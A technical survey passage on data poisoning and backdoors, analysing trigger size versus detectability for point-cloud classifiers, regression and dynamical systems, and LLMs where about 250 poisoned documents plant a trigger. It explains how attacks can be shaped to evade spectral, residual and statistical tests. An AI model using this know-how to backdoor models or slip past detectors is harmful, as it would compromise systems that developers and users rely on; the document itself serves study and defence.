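The rotation term also depends on where the origin lies. Li and colleagues scale each cloud to fit a cube in which all three coordinates run from 0 to 1, which puts the origin at a corner. If a cloud's points average out to the middle of the cube, their mean distance from that corner is at least 0.87, so 0.9 is a realistic assumption. If the same cloud were centered at the origin and its points had a mean distance of 0.4 from it, the bound for a 10° rotation would fall from 161 to about 71.

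Part of that difference is real movement, because turning an object about a distant corner also shifts it sideways, here by about 0.12. But normalisation easily removes a sideways shift, which is why Zhao and colleagues leave translations out of their analysis. Once re-centred, the two rotated clouds are identical, although one had a bound more than twice as large as the other. The replacement term is the same in either position because it depends only on differences between points. Whether the rotation's bound is three times the ball's or only 1.4 times therefore depends partly on where the origin is.

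Treating a rotation as a deviation at all is a further choice. Zhao and colleagues recommend the spectral norm as a "fair and universal standard" for comparing perturbations across datasets, but they apply it to AᵀA − I, which captures how much A stretches or squashes distances and is zero for every rotation. By their measure, a 10° turn and a half turn both have size 0, while enlarging an object by 1% has size 0.02. With Aᵀ − I, the half turn has size 2 and the enlargement 0.01. The two measures suit different purposes. Zhao and colleagues wanted to know whether a classifier copes with objects that a person would still recognise, and people recognise a chair that faces the other way. Aᵀ − I is useful in a dataset where every chair faces the same way, because a turned chair is unusual there and this measure counts the turn as a deviation.

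In the replacement term, r depends on how discarded points are paired with their replacements, which can't be seen in the finished cloud. In the main experiments the ball has radius 0.05 and its centre at (0.05, 0.05, 0.05), close to the corner at the origin. A discarded point in the opposite corner would be almost 1.7 from its replacement. So r = 1 is an assumption about which points the attacker discards, and a limit that held for every cloud in the cube would be about 87 instead of 51.

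A smaller example shows how much the pairing matters. Eleven points lie on a line at 0, 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1.0. An attacker deletes the point at 1.0 and adds one at −0.1. If the other rows keep their places in the matrix, one point has moved by 1.1, so k = 1 and r = 1.1. If every old point is instead paired with the new point just to its left, eleven points have each moved by 0.1, so k = 11 and r = 0.1. The clouds and the product k·r = 1.1 are the same under both pairings, but only the first pairing would violate a rule that no point may move by more than 0.5. A network such as PointNet, whose output does not depend on the order of the points, gives the same output in both cases.

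### Success rates

Li and colleagues tested the triggers on three collections of 3D shapes: ModelNet10, with ten categories; ModelNet40, with 9,843 training clouds and 2,468 test clouds; and ShapeNetPart, with 16 categories. They trained four networks on each collection (PointNet, PointNet++, PointCNN and DGCNN) and averaged the attack success rate over three runs. The target class was "table" for ModelNet10, "toilet" for ModelNet40 and "lamp" for ShapeNetPart.

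The poison-label attacks added either the ball or a 10° rotation to 5% of the training samples (about 490 clouds for ModelNet40) and changed those samples' labels to the target class.

In the clean-label attack, the attacker may alter only samples that already belong to the target class. Adding a ball to a correctly labelled table does little to make the network learn to use the ball, since the table's shape is already enough to predict the label. Li and colleagues therefore also rotated each of these samples by up to 25°, choosing the rotation that made a previously trained network's internal representation of the sample least like that of other samples in its class. This weakens the usual cues, so a network trained on these samples relies more on the ball. At test time the attacker adds only the ball. In the main experiments, this attack altered half the samples in the target class, or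 less than 5% of the dataset.

The table gives the range of success rates over the four networks.

| Attack | ModelNet10 | ModelNet40 | ShapeNetPart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison-label, ball | 97.5–100% | 97.0–100% | 97.5–100% |
| Poison-label, 10° rotation | 94.8–95.8% | 93.1–97.5% | 94.5–100% |
| Clean-label, rotation and ball | 46.8–82.5% | 50.9–66.0% | 48.3–66.6% |

The abstract's figure of "over 95%" for the poison-label attack is slightly high, since five of the twelve results for the rotation trigger are below 95%, though none is below 93%. Its figure of "around 50%" for the clean-label attack is somewhat low, since the twelve results average 58%. None of the attacks reduced ordinary accuracy much. *Appendix of "PointBA"* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2021) gives the accuracy of the same networks trained on clean data, and the largest drop in the 36 comparisons is about 1.2 percentage points.

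The optimised rotation accounts for much of the clean-label attack's success. On ModelNet10, with PointNet++, adding the ball without rotating the samples succeeded 23.8% of the time. Random rotations raised this to 40.2%, and optimised ones to 53.8%. Success also varied with the target class. When Li and colleagues targeted each ModelNet10 category in turn and poisoned half of its samples, the rate ranged from 23.1% for bathtubs (2.7% of the dataset) to 64.5% for chairs (22.2%). A smaller class gives the attacker fewer samples to poison. The poison-label attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time for every category.

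### Deviation, success and detection

A larger deviation did not reliably make the attack stronger. The ball consists of about 30 points, and replacing it with a single point cuts the replacement term by a factor of about 30 if r stays the same. On PointNet++, the poison-label attack with one point still succeeded on 97.0% of triggered inputs from ModelNet10 and 96.8% from ModelNet40, compared with 97.5% and 98.6% with the ball. At the smallest rotation angle tested, the trigger succeeded only 27.9% of the time, but Li and colleagues found that about 5° was enough for a high success rate. Increasing the angle from 20° to 40° nearly doubles the bound, but the success rate went from 93.6% to 93.2%.

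These results give an attacker good reason to keep the trigger small, since a bigger one gains little. They don't establish that a small trigger prevents detection. The derivation involves only a clean cloud, a transformation, an added object and a distance, so it would be equally valid if every defender could spot the ball at a glance. Li and colleagues name no detector and give no value of the bound below which one would fail. Their experiments with outlier removal and data augmentation tested neutralisation rather than detection, since they measured whether the backdoor still worked after the defence.

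One experiment in the appendix bears on detection. Li and colleagues gave a defender a clean set equal to 20% of ModelNet10 and trained a small classifier on it, using standard numerical descriptions of each object's shape. The defender then discarded training samples on which the classifier's confidence was below 0.4. This filter removed up to 82% of the poison-label samples but only 14% of the clean-label ones. It also discarded genuine samples amounting to as much as 24% of the dataset. If the 14% came from a run that discarded close to that many genuine samples, the filter was no better than chance at picking out clean-label poison.

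The bound would have suggested the opposite ranking. Under the assumptions above, a clean-label sample may deviate by up to 450, compared with 161 for the rotation trigger and 51 for the ball, but the clean-label samples were much harder to filter out. This is probably because the filter detects mismatches between an object's shape and its label. A toilet labelled "table" is an obvious mismatch with or without a ball beside it, while a table turned by 25° is still recognisably a table. Δ does not include labels, so no norm of Δ could have predicted the result. The comparison does not isolate the effect of deviation, because the two attacks also differ in their labels and most of the clean-label samples probably deviated by less than the maximum of 450. It does show that an attack with a higher limit on deviation can be detected less often.

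The inequality also doesn't include the number of poisoned samples, because it applies to one cloud at a time. The bound is 161 per cloud whether an attacker rotates one ModelNet40 cloud or 490 of them by 10°. A defender who estimated the orientation of every object in a well-aligned dataset might dismiss one rotated cloud as a scanning error, but would probably notice 490 clouds all rotated by exactly 10° about the same axis.

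## How count and distance affect statistical detection

As the example of the rotated clouds suggests, detection depends on both the number of altered samples and the size of each change. The natural variation in clean data determines how these two factors combine. If that variation is independent Gaussian noise, a small enough norm guarantees that no test can detect the poison. Real datasets violate the assumptions behind this guarantee in several ways.

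### A guarantee under Gaussian noise

Suppose each entry of the clean dataset is a fixed expected value plus independent Gaussian noise with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The attacker chooses Δ without seeing the noise and adds it to the data. The defender receives one dataset and has to decide whether it is clean or poisoned. To make the guarantee as strong as possible, assume the defender knows the expected values, σ and even Δ.

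The total variation distance (TV) between the clean and poisoned distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one event. A test raising an alarm is an event, so TV is the largest amount by which any test's detection rate can exceed its false-alarm rate. If the defender is equally likely to receive clean or poisoned data, the best possible accuracy is (1 + TV)/2.

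The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over clean datasets, of the logarithm of the ratio of the clean probability density to the poisoned one. It measures how much evidence a typical dataset gives about whether it was poisoned. It is easier to calculate than TV because the evidence from independent entries can be summed.

1. Take one entry x with expected value m, which the attacker moves by δ. The Gaussian density is proportional to exp(−(x − m)²/2σ²), so the logarithm of the ratio is [(x − m − δ)² − (x − m)²]/(2σ²), which simplifies to [δ² − 2δ(x − m)]/(2σ²).

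2. In clean data x − m averages zero, so the average of this expression is δ²/(2σ²).

3. Adding up all the entries gives KL = ‖Δ‖_F²/(2σ²), where ‖Δ‖_F is the Frobenius norm.

4. Pinsker's inequality states that TV ≤ √(KL/2) for any two distributions. Therefore TV ≤ ‖Δ‖_F/(2σ).

*Learning multivariate Gaussians with imperfect advice* (2024) gives the formula in step 3 for σ = 1. *The total variation distance between high-dimensional Gaussians* (Devroye, Mehrabian and Reddad, 2018) gives a more general version and the exact TV, which is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls within ‖Δ‖_F/(2σ) of zero.

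| Frobenius norm of Δ | Limit from Pinsker | Exact TV | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1σ | 0.05 | 0.04 | 52% |
| 1σ | 0.50 | 0.38 | 69% |
| 2σ | 1 | 0.68 | 84% |
| 4σ | none | 0.95 | 98% |

If an attacker alters k samples by at most r each, the change has a Frobenius norm of at most √k·r, so TV is at most √k·r/(2σ). Moving one row by σ and moving 100 rows by 0.1σ each both give a Frobenius norm of σ, so the two attacks are equally hard to detect, although the second has ten times the row-sum norm. The two attacks compared earlier, with 50 rows moved by 1 or 1,000 rows moved by 0.05, had equal row-sum norms, but if σ = 1, TV is almost 1 for the first and about 0.57 for the second.

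A small cap on the change to each pixel doesn't guarantee that the change to the whole image is hard to detect. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 moves the image a Euclidean distance of 1.74. If each value had independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, the change to each would be less than a sixth of a standard deviation, but the image as a whole would have moved by 8.7 standard deviations. A defender who knew the expected image and the pattern of changes could almost always tell whether the image had been altered.

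The guarantee also covers tests that use the trained model. As Devroye and colleagues note, applying a function to the data cannot increase TV, and training is a function of the data, though sometimes a random one. The same bound limits the damage, because if training on clean data almost never produces a model with the attacker's backdoor, training on the poisoned data does so with probability at most about TV. A clean-label attack with a Frobenius norm of 0.1σ would therefore fail at least 96% of the time, which is why some defenders deliberately add noise to training data.

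Poison that works reliably is statistically detectable, whatever the distribution of the data. Someone who knew the trigger could train a model on the suspect dataset and try the trigger on it, and this test would nearly always show correctly whether the dataset was poisoned. Such poison can therefore be undetectable only to defenders who lack some knowledge, such as what the trigger looks like, or the computing power to search for it.

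### Unequal variances

The features of real data vary by different amounts and are often correlated, and a covariance matrix Σ describes both. For Gaussian data with covariance Σ, the exact formula for TV still holds for a row δ if the covariance-scaled distance √(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ), also called the Mahalanobis distance, replaces ‖δ‖/σ. When the features are uncorrelated, this distance is the length of δ after each entry is divided by its feature's standard deviation.

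If two features have standard deviations of 1 and 0.01, a step of 0.1 is 0.1 standard deviations along the first feature and 10 along the second. The total variation distance (TV) is 0.04 for the step along the first and above 0.999999 for the step along the second.

A limit on Euclidean length therefore guarantees little unless the data varies enough in every direction. The inequality TV ≤ ‖Δ‖_F/(2σ) still holds if σ is the smallest standard deviation in any direction, but σ can be tiny for images because neighbouring pixels nearly always have similar values. It is zero for a collection of scanned digits whose corner pixels are always black, so even the faintest grey in a corner identifies a sample as poisoned. Devroye and colleagues point out that TV is 1 whenever two Gaussian distributions lie on different flat subspaces, however close those subspaces are.

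### The best direction for a trigger

Attackers have good reason to choose trigger directions in which the clean data varies little. *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (Wang, Xian et al., 2024) analyses an attack that picks each training sample with probability ρ, adds a fixed trigger η to it and changes its label to the target class. The paper calls the attack successful if, as the number of samples n grows, the poisoned model's errors on both clean and triggered inputs shrink as fast as a clean model's.

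The upper bound on the error has two parts. The first is the model's error on data like its training set, divided by 1 − ρ for clean inputs and by ρ for triggered ones, where ρ is the poisoning ratio. A high ratio therefore allows more error on clean inputs, and a low one allows the backdoor to fail more often. The second part depends on how often clean samples lie at least a quarter of the trigger's length from their class centre in the trigger's direction, because the model may confuse such samples with triggered ones. Fewer clean samples lie that far out if the trigger is longer, or if it points in a direction in which they quickly become rare with distance.

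For Gaussian data, the best direction for the trigger is the one with the smallest variance. A trigger in that direction succeeds if its squared length ‖η‖² is above a constant times ln n and fails if it is below a smaller constant times ln n. If the clean data has no variance in some direction, a trigger of any length in that direction succeeds.

Wang and colleagues checked this on two simulated classes centred at (−3, 0) and (3, 0), with a variance of 3 horizontally and 0.5 vertically. They used 100 samples, poisoned 20% of them on average, and tried triggers of length 1, 3 and 5 at five angles. Longer triggers gave fewer errors, and errors on triggered inputs were lowest when the trigger pointed vertically. They also put a small square patch on 5% of the images in CIFAR-10 and in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. As they raised the patch's pixel value from 1 to 30 (out of 255), accuracy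 on triggered inputs rose from 51% to 99% on CIFAR-10 and from 72% to 99% on MNIST.

This analysis measures whether attacks work, not whether they are detected, but it gives a reason to doubt that small triggers are hard to detect. The shortest trigger lies along the direction in which the clean data varies least, so a given length spans the most standard deviations there. The required length grows as √(ln n), as does the largest chance deviation among n Gaussian samples. A trigger that works along this direction may therefore be short in Euclidean terms but comparable to the most extreme values in the clean data, which a defender who measures only Euclidean length would miss.

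### Attackers who see the data

The Gaussian guarantee also requires the attacker to choose Δ before seeing the noise, and it can fail otherwise. Suppose the attacker rounds every value in a sample with ten features and σ = 1 to three decimal places, so that each change depends on the noise. No value moves by more than 0.0005, so the Frobenius norm of Δ is at most 0.0016, and the formula would put TV below 0.001. But ten Gaussian values would essentially never all end at the third decimal place by chance, so the defender can be certain that someone has altered the sample.

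An attacker who has seen the training set can also do more harm than one who knows only the distribution of the data. Deng, Garg and colleagues (2020) compared the two in *A Separation Result Between Data-oblivious and Data-aware Poisoning Attacks*. The target was Lasso, a regression method that selects relevant features by setting the coefficients of the others to zero. The attacker adds k samples of limited size and succeeds if Lasso then selects different features.

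They proved that for any k and any two probabilities, one lower than the other, there is a Gaussian problem in which no attacker who hasn't seen the data wins more often than the lower probability, while some attacker who has seen it wins at least as often as the higher one. Seeing the data helps because one irrelevant feature is usually close to being selected by chance, and only someone who has seen the data can tell which. In a simulation with 300 samples and 500,000 features, attackers who had not seen the data needed considerably more poisoned samples than those who had. The Gaussian guarantee therefore doesn't cover attackers who have seen the data.

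### The variance added by a shared shift

Real defenders don't know Δ, but they can look for its side effects. A shift shared by many samples adds variance in its own direction. Suppose the attacker shifts a fraction ε of the samples in a class by the same vector μ. The average of the class moves by εμ. The centre of the poisoned group is then (1 − ε)‖μ‖ from the new average, and the centre of the clean group is ε‖μ‖ from it. The added variance along μ is

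ε·(1 − ε)²‖μ‖² + (1 − ε)·ε²‖μ‖² = ε(1 − ε)‖μ‖².

Shifting 5% of the samples by 10σ adds 4.75σ² to the original variance of σ². When ε is small, the added variance is nearly the squared spectral norm of Δ divided by the number of samples. If the attacker moves every sample in a different direction, the spectral norm is much smaller and no single direction gains much variance.

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, call this trace a spectral signature and prove when it is strong enough to separate the two groups. Let σ² be an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. Their condition is

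‖μ‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε.

If this condition holds, the defender can find the direction of greatest variance in the mixed data, measure how far each sample lies from the average along that direction, and choose a cutoff. Less than a fraction ε of the clean samples lie beyond the cutoff, and less than a fraction ε of the poisoned samples lie within it.

With ε = 1%, the condition requires a shift of √600·σ, or about 24.5σ, and the proof works as follows:

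1. The shift adds 0.01 × 0.99 × 600σ², or 5.94σ², along μ. The direction of greatest variance has at least this much variance, of which at most σ² comes from the variation within the groups. The remaining 4.94σ² must come from the shift, so the two groups' centres are at least 22.3σ apart along that direction.

2. Chebyshev's inequality states that at most 1/t² of any distribution lies t or more standard deviations from its mean. So at most 1% of the clean samples are more than 10σ from the clean centre, which is itself about 0.2σ from the overall average. The defender can set the cutoff at 10.2σ.

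3. The poisoned centre is about 22.1σ from the overall average. A poisoned sample within the cutoff would have to be at least 11.9σ from its own centre, and at most 0.7% of them are.

The condition above applies to whole distributions. For a finite dataset, Tran and colleagues replace the 6 with 10 and require more samples as the number of features or 1/ε grows.

| Poisoned fraction of the class | Shift required | Shift required, finite dataset |
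|---|---|---|
| 1% | 24.5σ | 31.6σ |
| 5% | 11.0σ | 14.1σ |
| 10% | 7.7σ | 10.0σ |

These shifts are large because Chebyshev's inequality allows for the worst possible distribution. In Gaussian data, almost nothing lies 10σ from the mean, so much smaller shifts would be enough to separate the groups. Tran and colleagues call the constants "somewhat arbitrary". The condition is sufficient for detection but not necessary, so a shift of 20σ may still be detectable even though it falls below 24.5σ.

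Here σ is the standard deviation in the most variable direction, so a trigger along a direction with little variance can stand out by covariance-scaled distance and still fall far short of the condition. This is one reason the test often fails on raw pixels and works better on a network's internal representation, which amplifies the features the network uses to choose a class. This amplification is not guaranteed. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks (2019)*, the poisoned and clean images were so close together in the representation that the test usually found none of the poison.

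### Rare and weak shifts

A defender may know which direction to examine but not which samples the attacker has shifted. Donoho and Jin (2004) studied the general form of this problem in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*. In their model, each of n samples has a single score with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, and either all the scores have mean 0 or a small fraction have a higher mean.

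They write the shifted fraction as n^(−β), with β between ½ and 1, and the shift as σ√(2a ln n). (They use r for a, but r is already the radius.) The statistician Yuri Ingster had found the exact boundary between detectable and undetectable shifts. A test can separate the two cases if a is greater than

- β − ½, when β is at most ¾;
- (1 − √(1 − β))², when β is above ¾.

When n is very large, the two error rates of the best test add up to almost 0 above the boundary and almost 1 below it, where no test does much better than guessing. At any finite n the change is gradual, so the values that follow for n = 1,000,000 are approximate.

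| Shifted samples | Shift at the boundary | Rise in the average, in standard errors | Frobenius norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 251 | 1.7σ | 0.4 | 26σ |
| 32 | 2.6σ | 0.08 | 15σ |
| 4 | 3.6σ | 0.01 | 7σ |

The average would not reveal anything in any of these cases. The individual scores wouldn't either, since more than 4,000 clean samples in a million exceed 2.6σ by chance. A defender who knew which samples to check would be right more than 99.9% of the time in all three cases, because the Frobenius norms are so large, but detection is much harder without that knowledge. So although a Frobenius norm far below σ rules out detection, a norm of 15σ does not ensure it.

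Just above the boundary, the best evidence is often a slight excess of moderately high scores. Donoho and Jin detect this excess with a statistic called higher criticism. It compares the number of scores above a threshold with the number expected by chance, measures the difference in standard deviations, and takes the largest result over many thresholds. They proved that it works everywhere above the boundary, even if the defender doesn't know the fraction of shifted samples or the size of the shift. Testing only the highest score works equally well when β is at least ¾ (about 32 or fewer shifted samples in a million), but is weaker when there are more.

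In their 2015 review, *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects*, Donoho and Jin simulated a million scores and shifted about 1,000 of them by 2σ. Over 100 repetitions, higher criticism clearly separated these datasets from clean ones. A rough calculation shows why. The shift raises the average by only two standard errors, but it adds about 157 scores above 3σ. A clean dataset has about 1,350 such scores, with a standard deviation of 37, so the excess is more than four standard deviations.

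A defender can know that a dataset contains poison without being able to identify most of the poisoned samples. If the defender in this example deleted every sample scoring above 3σ, they would lose more than eight clean samples for each poisoned one removed, and about 840 of the 1,000 poisoned samples would remain. The exact boundary also depends on the noise being Gaussian, although *Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures* (Cai and Wu, 2012) derives corresponding boundaries for a much wider range of distributions.

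### Why a limit on the count is not enough

Some attackers use "stealth" to mean only a limit on k, the number of altered samples. Such a limit doesn't restrict how far those samples may move. Deng and colleagues limit the size of each poisoned sample because a single one could otherwise have an "infinitely large effect" on the trained model.

*Non-omniscient backdoor injection with a single poison sample* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) proves that one sample can be enough to plant a backdoor in linear regression and linear classification. Earlier bounds, such as those of Wang and colleagues, divide the error by the poisoned fraction, which makes them nearly useless when only one of n training samples is poisoned. In the new proof, the attacker does not need to see the training set but must know its size. The attacker must also choose a direction along which they know the mean and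 variance of the sum of all the clean samples' distances from zero.

The sample must also be long enough to outweigh the clean data in that direction. If the clean data has no extent there, the sample only has to overcome regularisation, a penalty in training that keeps the model's parameters small. For regression with typical settings, a length just above 1 is enough, and the model's predictions on clean inputs don't change. If the clean data has some extent there, the required length grows with the sum of the clean samples' distances in that direction. For example, 10,000 samples with an average distance of 0.01 have a sum of 100. If outputs lie between −1 and 1, the proof then requires a sample about 400 units long, which is 40,000 times as far out as the average clean sample.

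The experiments used the direction of smallest variance in four standard datasets. One poisoned sample made the models give the attacker's chosen output on every triggered test input. Accuracy on clean inputs fell by about one percentage point for a spam filter and 0.1 points for a detector of phishing websites. The sample had a length of 1 in the two regression datasets and 10 in the two classification datasets. If the clean data is centred near zero along those directions, these lengths are roughly 60 standard deviations for the phishing data, 100 and 500 for two others, and almost 400,000 for voice measurements from patients with Parkinson's disease.

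Peinemann and colleagues argue that an attacker who alters only a few samples can pass them off as measurement errors. Even so, a filter based on covariance-scaled distance would flag a sample 60 standard deviations out if the defender estimated the covariance from clean data. A search for the direction of greatest variance could easily miss the same sample. In a dataset of 2,000, one sample at distance 1 adds about 0.0005 to the variance in its direction. That would raise a variance of 0.0001 to about 0.0006, still far below the variance in most other directions.

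### A near-constant number of poisoned documents

For language models too, the number of poisoned samples may matter more than the fraction. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They trained half of the models on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter. The rest, which all had 600 million or 2 billion parameters, had half or twice as much training data per parameter. The poisoned documents made the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

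With 250 poisoned documents the backdoor worked at every model size, and with 100 it did not. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model but only 0.00016% for the largest, and the backdoor took hold at a similar stage of training in every model. In a separate experiment, Souly and colleagues varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5% while training a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had seen. They found the same when fine-tuning a finished model to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Further training on clean data gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor. Whether 250 documents would be enough for models much larger than 13 billion parameters is an open question.

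If an attack needs a constant number of poisoned documents, tests that depend on the poisoned fraction get weaker as datasets grow. Suppose each document has a single score with standard deviation σ, and the attacker shifts the scores of 250 documents. The table gives the shift that each of three detection methods would need.

| Method | 1 million documents | 20 million documents |
|---|---|---|
| Average rises by three standard errors | 12σ | 54σ |
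| Variance condition of Tran and colleagues | 155σ | 693σ |
| Best possible test (rare-and-weak boundary) | 1.7σ | 2.4σ |

The first two shifts grow with the square root of the number of documents, while the boundary hardly changes. A larger dataset therefore makes a fixed number of poisoned documents much harder to detect through averages and variances, but only slightly harder to detect by counting unusually high scores.

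A filter that judges each document separately would still catch the same share of the poison in a larger dataset, but raise more false alarms. If it wrongly flagged 0.1% of clean documents, a reviewer looking for the 250 poisoned ones would have to sort through about 1,000 clean documents in the smaller dataset and 20,000 in the larger. The poisoned documents in the gibberish experiment would probably be easy to recognise, since each contained at least 400 random tokens. Documents that switch from English to German would be harder to recognise, because ordinary web pages sometimes do the same.

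## Tests on linear systems and regression models

Few studies both limit the size of a poisoning attack and run detection tests on the resulting data. *Analysis and Detectability of Offline Data Poisoning Attacks on Linear Dynamical Systems* (Russo, 2022) does both for data recorded from a physical system. In one example, a standard test easily detects an attack with a small norm, but in another, several standard tests miss an attack with a very large norm.

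### A linear dynamical system and its residuals

Engineers often describe a machine or a building as a linear dynamical system, in which the next state depends on the current state and the current input:

x_{t+1} = A·x_t + B·u_t + w_t.

The state x_t is a list of measurements at time t, such as the temperatures of the rooms in a building. The input u_t is a list of control settings, such as the power of each heater, and w_t is random noise. The matrices A and B give the effects of the current state and the input. An engineer who doesn't know them can record the system for T steps and estimate them by least squares, which picks the matrices that make the total squared prediction error as small as possible. The errors that remain are the residuals,

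R_t = x_{t+1} − Â·x_t − B̂·u_t,

where Â and B̂ are the estimates. Since engineers use such estimates to design controllers, an attacker who alters the recording can make the controller misbehave.

Let X be the recorded states, with one row per time step, and U the recorded inputs. Russo limits the attacker's changes relative to the data:

‖ΔX‖_F ≤ δ‖X‖_F and ‖ΔU‖_F ≤ δ‖U‖_F.

Here δ is a single number. If δ = 0.05, the Frobenius norm of the changes is at most 5% of the norm of the data.

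Unlike the samples in earlier sections, the rows of X depend on each other. Each recorded state is the outcome of one step and the starting point of the next, so altering it spoils two predictions. Substituting the altered data into the equation for the system gives an effective noise of

w_t + Δx_{t+1} − A·Δx_t − B·Δu_t.

The estimation error tends to grow with this effective noise and shrink as the recorded states and inputs get larger. An attacker can therefore increase the error by adding noise or by making the system appear to have moved less than it did.

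### A small attack that a residual test detects

One of Russo's experiments used a 200-step recording of a system with four state variables, one input and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The attacker maximized the total squared residual within the limit above, as an indirect way to spoil the estimates. Russo computed these attacks with three methods, the simplest of which drew 100 random changes and kept the most effective. A test of the residuals' variance easily detected the attacks even when δ was small.

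The test works because the total squared residual varies little when the data are clean. If the noise is Gaussian and the engineer knows its variance, the total divided by that variance follows a chi-squared distribution. Here the distribution has 4 × (200 − 5) = 780 degrees of freedom, so its mean is 780 and its standard deviation is about 39.5, or about 5% of the mean.

Suppose each state variable has a typical size of 1 and the attacker adds an independent random error of 0.05 to every entry. The change is only 5% of the typical size of a state variable, but half the standard deviation of the noise. It raises the expected total squared residual by at least (0.05/0.1)², or 25%, which is about five standard deviations of that total. The limit δ is relative to the size of the states, while the test, like the Gaussian bound in the previous section, measures the change relative to the much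 smaller noise. The attack's Frobenius norm is about 1.4, or 14 times the standard deviation of the noise.

Russo proves that an attack independent of the noise cannot lower the expected squared residual. An attacker who has seen the recording can break the independence assumption, because the recorded states contain the noise. The attacker in this experiment used the recording, but the test still worked. The test requires the engineer to know the noise variance at least roughly.

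The attack can also make neighbouring residuals correlated, because each altered state affects two consecutive predictions. The residuals of a clean recording are almost uncorrelated. An engineer can test for this correlation without knowing the noise variance.

### A large attack that tests of the inputs miss

In Russo's other example, the attacker leaves the states unchanged and replaces every input with a fresh random draw from the same distribution. The difference between two independent draws has twice the variance of one, so ‖ΔU‖_F is about √2 times ‖U‖_F, or 28 times the limit at δ = 0.05.

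An engineer who chose the inputs at random knows how they should be distributed, and can check their shape, their total size and whether successive values are independent. The replaced inputs have exactly the same distribution as the originals, so they pass these checks just as often, and no test that uses only the inputs can do better than chance.

The recorded inputs are no longer related to the states, so the estimate of B tends to zero as the recording gets longer. The engineer would conclude, for instance, that the heaters have no effect on the temperature.

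The partial F-test detects this by checking whether the inputs help to predict the states. The engineer fits the model once without the inputs and once with them, and gets total squared residuals of S₀ and S₁. For one state variable and one input, the statistic is

Z = (S₀ − S₁) / (S₁/(T − 3)).

If the inputs have no effect, Z averages about 1 and exceeds roughly 4 only 5% of the time. Russo calculated Z for a system with A = 0.7, B = 0.5 and a noise standard deviation of 1.

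| Steps recorded | Z, clean inputs | Z, replaced inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 7.35 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 29.05 | 0.62 |
| 1,000 | 233.35 | 0.15 |

(One caption in the paper gives the shortest recording as 15 steps and the appendix gives 30. The clean value should be near B²T divided by the noise variance, or 0.25T here, which fits 30.)

A high value on this test is reassuring, while a low value is a warning if the engineer knows that the input should matter. Because this reverses the usual reading, the 5% significance level is the chance of missing the attack, and the rate of false alarms depends on the noise and the length of the recording. When Russo raised the noise standard deviation to 10, the clean values were 0.07, 0.82 and 0.84, all far below the cutoff. Russo writes that a difference becomes detectable at 1,000 steps, where the replaced inputs gave 0.20, but both recordings fall below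 the cutoff, so the test would not distinguish them. By the formula above, a clean recording this noisy would need several thousand steps to exceed the cutoff reliably.

The residual-variance test can also detect the replaced inputs. The heaters' real effect remains in the temperatures, and the false inputs cannot account for it, so it ends up in the residuals. In the example with a noise variance of 1, the residual variance rises to 1.25. This increase is more than five standard errors in a recording of 1,000 steps, but only about one in a recording of 30.

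### An attack designed around the tests

Russo then gave the attacker the harder problem of maximizing the error in the estimates while keeping several test statistics almost unchanged. The relative size of the changes still had to be within δ, and so did the relative change in the total squared residual, in the partial F value, and in each of 25 measures of correlation between residuals at different times. The system was the same one with four state variables, now recorded for 500 steps, so the attacker had 2,504 numbers to choose.

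At δ = 0.05, the average error was about 2 in the estimate of A and 0.15 in the estimate of B. An error with a spectral norm of 2 means that for some state of length 1, the predicted next state is wrong by a distance of 2. This attack had more than double the effect of the one that maximised the residuals, yet the test statistics showed no sign of an anomaly. Leverage, which measures how unusual each step's state and input are, showed no sign either, although the attacker's constraints did not include it.

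Both attacks obeyed the same kind of limit on the norm, but the tests still detected the first. The second escaped them because the attacker had also constrained the statistics they use. It succeeded under narrow conditions, since the attacker saw the whole recording and knew nearly all the tests in advance. The 5% allowance also suits a recording of this length. Over 500 steps, the total squared residual has a standard deviation of about 3.2%, so a 5% change is unremarkable, but a 10% change would be about three standard deviations. At larger values of δ, Russo found more isolated peaks in the residuals, which a constraint on their total does not prevent. An attacker could limit each step separately, but this would weaken the attack.

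### Trading damage for a lower risk of detection

Another way to design such an attack is to make the risk of detection part of the attacker's objective. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, study models that predict a number, such as the interest rate on a loan. Their attacker knows the training data and the model but not the defence, may choose both the features and the labels of the poisoned samples, and maximises

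α × damage − (1 − α) × risk.

Damage is the poisoned model's mean squared error on clean data. The weight α runs from 0 to 1. At α = 1 the attacker cares only about damage, and at α = 0.1 mostly about avoiding detection. The researchers rescale the two terms because the detection-risk term can otherwise dominate for most values of α.

The risk term depends on e, a sample's distance from the prediction of a model trained on clean data, and s, the standard deviation of the clean residuals. For a single poisoned sample, the risk is proportional to (e² − s²)². It is zero when the sample lies exactly s above or below the clean regression line, and it is nine times as large at a distance of 2s as on the line itself. The attacker therefore has reason to place the sample far enough from the line to shift it but close enough to look ordinary. If the clean residuals are Gaussian, about a third of genuine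 samples lie more than s from the line.

This quantity differs from any norm of Δ. A poisoned sample can move a long way in feature space without adding to the risk, as long as its label is no farther from the line than before. Even a small change to the label affects the risk if the sample originally lay exactly on the line.

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues argue that attackers will often prefer to poison more samples by a smaller amount each. Much training data comes from sensors, and organisations tend to buy sensors from a few suppliers, so a weakness in one device is likely to exist in many. Once an attacker can compromise one sensor, compromising a hundred more may take little extra effort.

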